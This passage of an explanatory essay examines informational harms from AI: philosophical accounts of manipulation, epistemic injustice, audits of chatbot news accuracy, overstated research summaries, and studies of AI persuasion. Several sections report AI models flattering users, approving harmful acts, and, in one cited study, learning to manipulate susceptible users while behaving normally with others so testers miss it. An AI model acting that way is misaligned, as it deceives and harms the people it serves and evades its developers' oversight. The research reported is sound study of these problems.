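Robert Noggle argues instead that manipulation is bad because it works by getting people to make mistakes, and mistakes are bad. The driver did make mistakes about the doctor and the deadline, but he could have made equally serious ones by misreading a leaflet, and he wouldn't have felt violated by that. Massimo Renzo's account fits that feeling better. Renzo argues that a manipulator takes over a person's ability to act on reasons and uses it for the manipulator's own ends. The driver reasoned sensibly from what he had been told, and the pharmacy used his reasoning to increase its profits. He can object to being treated that way regardless of how his summer went.

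### Whether "process harm" is a harm or a wrong

AI researchers handle this debate by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* traces process harm to the manipulative elements of persuasion. Rational persuasion therefore involves no process harm, but it can still end badly. For example, someone might follow good advice and give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation always involves some process harm, to a person's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking, and may also lead to a bad outcome.

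| | The driver stays well | The driver falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist recommends the newer tablets for honest reasons | No harm | Outcome harm |
| The chatbot poses as a doctor to sell them | Process harm | Process harm and outcome harm |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adopts the same distinction and sets two conditions for outcome harm: the manipulation has to change what a person believes or does, and the change has to be against their interests. The driver's case meets only the first condition, so on this scheme he suffered a process harm but no outcome harm.

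The argument that being misled is a harm in itself moves rather quickly from wrong to harm. The *Mechanism-Based Approach* starts from the common philosophical view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against it even if other reasons outweigh it, and concludes that, on many accounts, some harm is inherent in the process. But wrongs and harms are different. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may harm her rival without wronging him, while a stranger who takes one unseen step onto someone's land wrongs the owner but barely affects the owner's life.

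Failed attempts show the gap most clearly. Suppose the driver laughs at the "doctor", closes the chat and buys the old tablets. His reasoning is intact and he believes nothing false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* holds that an attempt at manipulation can harm people regardless of its impact. The pharmacy clearly tried to cheat the driver, but it is hard to say what the attempt damaged.

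"Process harm" therefore seems mainly to describe a wrong. It also covers some real harm, when the process leaves people less able to judge for themselves, as it did when the driver came to trust a doctor who didn't exist. The philosophical literature on manipulation tends to distinguish wrongs from harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target, since it can also benefit him, though any harm makes it worse. Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, likewise objects both that manipulation is an affront to people's dignity and that it may get them to choose what is good for the manipulator and bad for themselves.

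Calling manipulation a wrong rather than a harm changes how it can be defended. A company could defend a manipulative health coach by showing that its users lost weight. That is relevant to a charge of harm, because benefits can offset harms, but it is a poor defence against a charge of wrongdoing, just as theft isn't excused because the owner would have wasted the money.

The question also matters for law, because under the harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, harm to others gives the state a moral reason to use coercion. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) calls this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. If the pharmacy wronged the driver without harming them, a regulator who relies on the harm principle has little basis for acting, and EU law requires "significant harm" in any case. Feinberg wrote that any interference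 with a voluntary action invades a person's interest in liberty, but that the harm may be too trivial to support a strong claim. A liberal might then have to rely on another principle, that infringing someone's autonomy is seriously wrong even when it does them only trivial harm. That principle looks like the right basis for rules against fake doctors.

A wrong also needs a wrongdoer. An earthquake can harm people without wronging them, and a chatbot may be more like an earthquake than a con man. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a system manipulates when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. In the driver's case, the pharmacy is almost certainly to blame if it told the chatbot to pose as a doctor. If the pharmacy asked only for higher sales and the model posed as a doctor without being told to, the blame depends on what the pharmacy and the developer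 should have foreseen and checked.

The category is still useful for testing, whether we call the process a harm or a wrong, because manipulation makes bad choices more likely and developers can look for it in a model's answers before anyone suffers as a result. The *Mechanism-Based Approach* also claims a widespread consensus against process harms, but that is more doubtful. Shlomo Cohen, for example, counts many small kindnesses that smooth over awkward conversations as manipulation and concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad".

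### Advertising, paternalism and censorship

If hidden influence wrongs people, a good deal of advertising wrongs them too. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Robert Arrington, however, argued that advertising seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics overestimate its power.

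Susser and colleagues draw a sensible line between acceptable advertising and manipulation. A health website can carry a banner with a doctor's contact details, but it would be manipulative for a psychiatrist to aim adverts at people he suspects of being depressed, at the hours when they feel worst. The same line separates a chatbot that lists what a product includes from one that invents a deadline. Some advertising falls on the wrong side, which is an acceptable result because inventing a deadline was wrong long before chatbots existed. The objection does succeed against anyone who would condemn every appeal to feeling, since people dress up for job interviews and nobody thinks this harms the interviewer.

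A more serious worry is that if misleading people is a harm in itself, governments could suppress a claim without finding anyone who had lost anything by it. They could also protect adults from messages those adults are glad to hear.

The autonomy account has a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because on that account manipulating people is wrong even when it is for their own good. A health ministry would be guilty of this if its chatbot used invented statistics to frighten people into exercising. Sunstein's version starts from the idea that people know their own interests best and should be able to decide free of manipulation.

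The charge of censorship is harder to answer, and it still holds for contested subjects. A regulator can forbid fake doctors and fake deadlines without ruling on which tablet is better, because they misrepresent facts about the seller that the seller knows. But before an official can call an answer about a disputed treatment or a tax proposal distorted because it leaves out too much, someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that talk of manipulation can itself become a way of undermining people's choices, especially those of people outside the elite. People can easily dismiss voters they disagree with as dupes.

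### Wronging someone as a knower

So far the driver has been receiving information, but people can also be wronged when they are the ones who know something. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for injustices to do with knowledge and understanding, and distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of a prejudice against who he is. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experience and explain it to others.

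*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates the first kind with Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its water supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarmingly high levels of lead. For the second kind, the paper cites transgender people in societies with little understanding of gender variance, where others misread their experiences and they may have trouble getting healthcare, work or housing. The paper also acknowledges the criticism that Fricker gave too little credit to earlier Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas.

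Kay and colleagues then describe four forms the problem takes with generative AI. A model can repeat and amplify prejudices from its training data, or people can use it to fabricate prejudiced content on purpose. A model can also lack the concepts to interpret some people's experiences. And it can give people unequal access to information, as a pharmacy's chatbot would if it listed side effects in English but not in Somali.

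They add that testimonial injustice between people involves too little trust in a speaker, while with an algorithm it also involves too much trust in the machine. Suppose the driver tells his manager that the newer tablets make him dizzy. The manager asks the chatbot, which says that they never do, and sends him out on his round. The driver is equally dizzy whatever the manager's reason for doubting him, but Fricker's concept applies if the reason is that he is an immigrant. If the manager would have believed a chatbot over anyone, the mistake is a more ordinary kind of bad judgement.

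*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) defines epistemic injustice more widely, as anything that entails "being wronged in its capacity as a knower", with or without prejudice in society at large. One type Mollema lists is epistemic domination, Keith Harris's term for a relationship in which one side can control what evidence the other has. Parents have this power over small children, often to the children's benefit, but forcing fabricated evidence on someone is a harmful use of it. The lucky driver's case fits this rather well, because his only evidence about the tablets came from the chatbot, which had made some of it up.

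The definition refers to a wrong, which fits the reading of process harm above. But the idea also includes harm to other people. When the authorities in Flint disbelieved the residents, everyone who might have acted on their warning lost the benefit of it. Fricker holds that such injustices hurt the whole community because it loses what the ignored people know.

Mollema adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", the argument that language models present one mainly Western way of describing the world as if it were neutral, and gradually wear away the concepts of other cultures. This is partly an empirical claim, and supporting it would take evidence that relying on chatbots causes people to stop using their own concepts. If it does happen, a language community could lose concepts that no individual member owned.

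### Losses that no single person can claim

Some collective harms are just small individual harms added together. If a million customers each pay £3 extra because of an invented doctor, they pay an extra £3 million in total, though hardly anyone would go to court over £3. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* makes the similar point that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

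Luck also matters less when the chatbot lies to many customers. Its lies help one driver avoid a crash, but among a million customers there will be others for whom the newer tablets are the wrong choice. A pharmacy that decides to deceive all its customers can't know which of them will benefit. Even someone who thinks the lucky driver suffered no harm can therefore object to the sales policy because of the harm it will predictably do to others.

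A life full of lies might be worse for a person even if no single lie did any harm. Adding up the harm from each lie would miss this, since the total would seem to be zero. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what would become of our self-respect if so many of our choices were manipulated to suit someone else's view of our best interest. They also see a political loss. In a democracy, we count votes because we assume that people can make up their own minds, so manipulation that threatens this capacity also threatens the reason for counting votes.

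Deception can damage shared sources of knowledge even when every individual customer is happy. The driver might leave a sincere five-star review praising the doctor on the chat line, making later customers a little more likely to believe the "doctor". If the deception is exposed, people may stop trusting real doctors who answer questions online. Someone who then ignores good advice has suffered a loss, but she can't trace it to any one conversation.

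Feinberg's account can accommodate this through what he calls pooled interests, in which people succeed or fail together. Reliable medical advice is arguably an interest of this kind, like a town's water supply. The pharmacy may still be to blame even though its lies alone would make no noticeable difference to public trust. One factory among hundreds on a river makes no noticeable difference either, but regulators limit what each factory may discharge without waiting to find out which factory's waste made which people ill.

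Informational harm is harder to measure than pollution in a river. An inspector can test water for lead, but nobody has a similar test for the health of a society's knowledge. This is the last of the standard objections to informational harm, and its force depends on what is being measured. Manipulative conduct is the easiest to measure, because researchers can read a chatbot's answers and count the invented doctors. The effect on a person's autonomy is harder. Klenk and Hancock want research on the experiences that lead people to feel that their autonomy is compromised, but the driver doesn't feel this, because he doesn't know he was misled. Researchers would have to tell him the truth and then ask whether he minded. His answer would be informative, but it could be affected by having just learned that he was fooled, and it wouldn't show how much any resentment should count compared with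 a crash.

The objection largely holds for shared knowledge. There is no society without chatbots to compare with this one, and trust in doctors or newspapers can fall for many reasons. A fall in trust also isn't clearly a sign of damage, since people who learn that some online doctors are invented are right to trust online doctors less.

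## How AI answers distort the truth

An AI answer can mislead people even if nobody intended it to. The model may leave out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion, overstate a finding, or credit a real person with something they never said. It may present a weak claim as equal to a strong one, which is called false balance, or agree with a user who is wrong.

| Distortion | Accurate version | Distorted version |
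|---|---|---|
| Omission | Scientists had enough information to investigate 29 of the 219 weather disasters of 2024. Climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. | Climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. |
| Overgeneralisation | In a 26-week trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is a safe and effective way for young people with type 2 diabetes to control their blood sugar. |
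| Misattribution | Ukraine's economy minister called the minerals deal "balanced and fair". | President Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair". |
| False balance | This allergy tablet makes many people drowsy. | Some sources say this tablet causes drowsiness, but others disagree. |
| Agreement with the user | Don't drive until you know how the tablet affects you. | You know your own body, so you should be fine to drive. |

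The climate and minerals examples are ChatGPT answers from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The diabetes example is a summary by the model Llama 3.3, from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The two allergy tablet examples are invented.

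Both numbers in ChatGPT's sentence about the climate came from its source. But 25 out of 219 is 11 percent, while 25 out of 29 is 86 percent, so a reader would get nearly the opposite impression.

False balance is harder to catch because a checker has to know how strong the evidence is on each side. The EBU and BBC did not score it separately, but the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that the assistants treated all sources as equally reliable and put personal blogs alongside established news organisations. Giving only one side can also mislead people. When asked what China exports, Copilot cited a Czech article about a radio debate and reported only one of the two opposing views.

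### Answers about the news

In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", in 14 languages and rated 2,709 answers. The EBU and BBC report that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81 percent had at least one problem when smaller ones are included.

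Poor sourcing was the most common fault and a significant problem in 31 percent of answers. Some cited a page that didn't contain the claim, and others gave no links. Inaccuracy was a significant problem in 20 percent of answers and missing context in 14 percent. Some errors were very basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

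Gemini raised the average a good deal. It had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with about 34 percent for the other three assistants together. It often attributed a claim to a broadcaster but linked to another organisation or gave no link. For example, it told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" believed Orbán had undermined democracy, when SVT had only reported on the critics.

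The test may have encouraged this behaviour, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed this request only in how it worded its answers. People who ask without that prefix might see fewer false attributions.

The choice of questions also affects the result. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 45 percent figure therefore applies to this set of news questions and is not a general error rate for chatbots.

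The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025, although the BBC changed its method slightly and used some paid versions in the first round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026.

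In 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI used different questions and criteria from the earlier test, so its result can't show whether the assistants have got better or worse since 2025.

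### Whether people would do better without AI

None of these figures shows that people should avoid chatbots, because the alternative might be worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots directly with search engines. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had recently spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

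The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average, and failed less often than the search engines. But the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Bing's usually didn't.

One of the false stories was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. When NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had done it, all of them rejected the premise, whereas a model that always agreed with its users would have given a reason.

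NPR used lenient criteria for this comparison. A search engine passed if at least one relevant result on the first page didn't repeat the falsehood, and a chatbot passed if it challenged the falsehood anywhere in its answer. Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and expressed doubt only in its sixth paragraph, where many readers would miss it. The sample was also small, and Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

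A year earlier, NewsGuard's results had looked much worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots were spreading false information at twice the rate of the year before. In that time, their makers had connected them to the web and let them answer more questions. EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's finding that the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025.

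A chatbot's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the sources it finds. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models did poorly at fact-checking even with web search, but better when researchers gave them high-quality evidence. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools make more errors on subjects with many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

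Good sources don't guarantee a faithful answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims in the summaries that Google puts at the top of its search results. The cited websites were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 percent, and for the other 7 percent the researchers found nothing on the subject in the text they could retrieve. The quality of the source made little difference to how well it supported the claim.

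A summary can also pass this kind of check and still leave out the most important information. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of Google's summaries on pregnancy and baby care, in which the vast majority omitted basic medical safeguards.

### Summaries that overstate research

Scientists usually limit their conclusions to the people they studied, but a summary can easily lose those limits. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes. A summary might apply a result to a whole category of people, turn a finding into advice, or move a result from the past tense to the present, as when a trial's finding that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats became a statement that it "does not" cause them.

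One study compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If, for example, 20 percent of the experts' summaries contained one (odds of 1 to 4), about 55 percent of the AI summaries would, which is less than three times as many.

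Asking the AI model DeepSeek for accuracy made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the 100 original abstracts contained one. When the researchers simply asked DeepSeek to summarise them, 46 of its summaries did, and when they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies, 87 did. Summaries by three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained one. Lowering a model's temperature to zero, which makes its choice of words less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

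These models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The measure also counts every broader conclusion, even when the evidence justifies it. The change of tense in the coffee example would probably mislead few readers, but a doctor who reads that a drug is "safe and effective" might prescribe it to patients unlike those in the trial.

Human writers overstate research as well. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, 108 already contained a broad conclusion by the same measure. The writers at *NEJM Journal Watch* are also an unusually careful comparison group. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether AI summaries are any worse than press releases.

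They suggest that human raters may have taught the models this habit by preferring confident answers that seem to apply to everyone. They didn't test this either, but the same kind of training is a plausible explanation for sycophancy.

### How models learn to agree

Suppose the van driver tells a chatbot that he has just taken an allergy tablet and feels fine to drive. If the human raters who help train the model prefer a reply that agrees with him to one that advises him to wait, the training rewards agreement. Over many such comparisons, the model learns that agreement tends to earn a good rating, and it starts agreeing with users in conversations that no rater saw, without being instructed to flatter them.

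Users can reinforce a model's flattery. Those who like it come back more often and give more good ratings, which the developer may use in the next round of training. A company that judges its product by how much people use it has little reason to intervene, although OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer to hear that they are right. Participants rated flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality than answers that didn't take their side, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so their experiments don't show that the ratings cause sycophancy. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop is better evidence for that link, because training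 for customer satisfaction there raised both the ratings and the number of unsupported claims.

Earlier research mostly looked at whether models agree with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which the model approves of the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. For example, it may tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

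Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the poster in all of these disputes. On average, the models' answers cleared the poster of fault in 51 percent of cases. On another 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, 47 percent of the answers that clearly took a position were approving. A model whose answers clear about half of the people a forum has blamed is a poor source of outside opinion, though Reddit users can be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

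### What flattery does to people's judgment

In their first experiment on users, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about one of these disputes from the author's point of view. Each participant then saw an AI answer that either defended the author or agreed with the forum. Those who saw the answer defending the author rated the author's behaviour 2.04 points higher on a seven-point scale from wrong to right. They also scored 1.45 points lower on willingness to apologise or make amends.

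In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to flatter people and another not to, and checked that the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.04 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points. The effects were smaller than with the written disputes, perhaps because people had already formed a view of their own conflicts.

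The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to raise their point of view. This may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise. Allowing for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI barely changed the results, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to unusually gullible people.

These experiments compared people who used a flattering model with people who used a critical one, not with people who got no advice. Some of the difference may come from the critical model persuading people that they were partly at fault. If so, the result is also evidence that an AI answer can correct a mistaken belief, though nobody could check who had been right in the real conflicts. The researchers also asked people right after the conversation what they would do, but did not measure whether they later apologised.

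Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science*. Its three experiments, with 2,405 participants, confirmed that even one flattering conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. The Decoder reports that a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference, and neither did telling people that the answer came from an AI. Labeling the chatbot as an AI would therefore probably not solve the problem.

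### Effects on society

Search engines have long influenced what people read, but they used to leave people to choose among several sources. Now they often give a finished answer first. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches on Google and got an AI summary for 13.7 percent of them, and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The summaries appeared less often for politically sensitive topics. Google says it withholds them on sensitive subjects but doesn't publish its criteria.

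The effect on reading habits is fairly well measured. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent without making users more satisfied. Another study they cite estimated that the summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Chatbots reach fewer people, but their share is growing. The EBU and BBC reported that around 7 percent of people used AI assistants for news each week in 2025, and Advanced Television reports 10 percent for 2026, citing the Reuters Institute's survey. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

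AI companies have therefore become gatekeepers to some extent, but this doesn't necessarily leave the public less well informed, because the pages people no longer click on might have been worse than the AI answers. In an experiment with mock search pages, which Xu and colleagues also cite, researchers showed that reading AI summaries can shift people's attitudes and their support for policies. Such a shift could bring people closer to the truth or further from it.

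AI answers could also do slower damage by reducing publishers' advertising income. At least half of the pages that Google's summaries cite carry display adverts, and their publishers earn nothing from people who read the summary and don't visit the page. If enough publishers stop reporting, later AI answers will have less to draw on. This is still a prediction, although some publishers already blame Google's summaries for severe losses.

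AI answers could also make people's views converge. If millions of people ask the same few models about a tax proposal, they may all get the same arguments and the same mistakes. Readers of a hundred newspapers would also see many mistakes, but they would see different ones and could correct each other. To measure convergence, researchers would have to track people's opinions over time and separate the influence of chatbots from that of news, friends and politicians.

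Some evidence also suggests that AI answers could divide people. In the tests by the EBU and BBC, ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. This example proves little by itself because the answers came from different assistants. But NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Such differences could lead people who share a language to agree more with one another and less with everyone else.

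AI text could also distort later models that are trained on it. Suppose one in ten human-written pages about an allergy tablet mentions drowsiness, but only one in twenty pages generated by a model trained on them does. If the next model were trained only on those generated pages and halved the rate again, the warning would appear in one page in forty. Computer scientists have seen rare information disappear in such simulations, mostly where each model is trained only on the previous model's output. Developers can also train on human writing and filter the text they collect, so the simulations don't show how much information future models will lose.

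What people publish still affects what models say. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has been publishing more articles as propagandists use AI to write them. But Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers about false stories.

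## How AI systems manipulate people

A chatbot can distort the truth without anyone intending it, but persuasion is meant to produce a result, such as a sale, a vote or a change of mind. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, though the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose a woman opens her gym's chat window to cancel her £40-a-month membership. The gym wants to keep her, and its chatbot could try to do so in several ways.

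| What the chatbot does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Points out that she swam nine times last month, which would have cost £63 at the single-swim price | Rational persuasion |
| Shows a "Pause for a month" button above the "Cancel" button | Nudge |
| Recalls that she once admitted to giving up on everything, and asks whether she is doing it again | Manipulation |
| Says that rejoining costs £200, when it is free | Deception |
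| Threatens to post her "before" photos on the gym's website if she leaves | Coercion |

She can check the price of nine swims, and can ignore it if she is moving to another town. The guilt trip gives her no reason to think the membership is worth £40. If it works, it does so by making her feel too bad to think about the money. The lie about rejoining leaves her reasoning intact but gives it a false premise, which is why many writers count deception as a form of manipulation. Coercion is different: she may understand her situation perfectly, but she stays because the gym has made leaving worse.

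Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people make better choices. The order of the buttons fits that description only if pausing is better for most members. If the gym put "Cancel" under six menus, Sunstein would call it "sludge", which means making something harder than necessary to discourage people from doing it.

Some nudges may also be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who tells patients that 90 percent survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree to it if told that 10 percent die. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, but that may not excuse choosing the version that sways patients. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival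 out of the doors.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which doesn't fit the guilt trip well, because guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss. The philosopher Radim Belohrad suggests that only the intention has to be hidden, but the woman knows that the gym wants her money. A definition that required an influence to bypass reason completely would also be too narrow, covering little besides hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. Including influence that merely weakens a person's reasoning avoids both problems, though it leaves some cases to judgement.

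### Why a chatbot might manipulate

The simplest explanation for the guilt trip is that someone told the chatbot to use one. A manager at the gym may have instructed it in the system prompt to make departing members feel guilty. A fraudster or a political campaign can give a model similar instructions. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers also tell the model what to argue for.

The gym's chatbot could also end up guilt-tripping members without anyone asking for it. Suppose the gym tests several versions and keeps the one that loses the fewest members. If guilt works, the winning version will probably use it, and the manager may never read the conversations. Companies that judge a chatbot by how long people use it face the same problem. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute described studies that followed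 people over time and found that they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A company that counted only hours of use would see this as a success. The studies also found that attachment was strongest when the AI made a moderate effort to build a relationship.

Training can make a model manipulative before any business deploys it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and treat everyone else normally. A developer who tested such a model on a few typical users would probably miss the manipulation.

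Those users were simulated, but more concrete examples followed the next year. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and Liang and colleagues found unsupported sales claims in their simulated shop. Gausen worries more broadly that training on what people prefer in the moment may produce behaviour that is bad for them later.

The remedy for manipulation depends on its cause. If a gym's system prompt includes an instruction to make people feel guilty, the gym can delete it in a minute, and a developer can train the model to refuse such instructions. Neither step helps much if the model learned to use guilt because it got good ratings for doing so.

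### Persuasion by quantity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

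| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

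AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants talked to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, they raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

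The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and writing faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds.

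Earlier work had suggested that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and other psychological techniques were less effective than facts and evidence, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

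Further training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to build a highly persuasive model, though in this study the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, a surprisingly small effect given how much people have worried about personalised political messages.

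More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78 percent under other instructions. Nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate with the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

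However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pressed to make many factual claims may run out of true ones. The audience is unlikely to correct it. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

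It is debatable whether persuading people by the number of claims is manipulation. A gym's chatbot that sends a woman 37 claims about prices, fitness and heart disease in a quarter of an hour hides nothing, and she can stop reading. But rational persuasion depends on reasons that a person can inspect and reject, and nobody can inspect 37 claims in that time.

The answer depends partly on why giving more arguments is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little weight, or that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the listener cares about. In both cases the woman would be responding to reasons. The researchers also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, she would be responding to the length of the list, and thirty weak arguments might be as persuasive as thirty good ones.

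A follow-up in September 2026 gives some evidence against this last explanation. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, but after five to ten months the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had of theirs. Among the people who answered again, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

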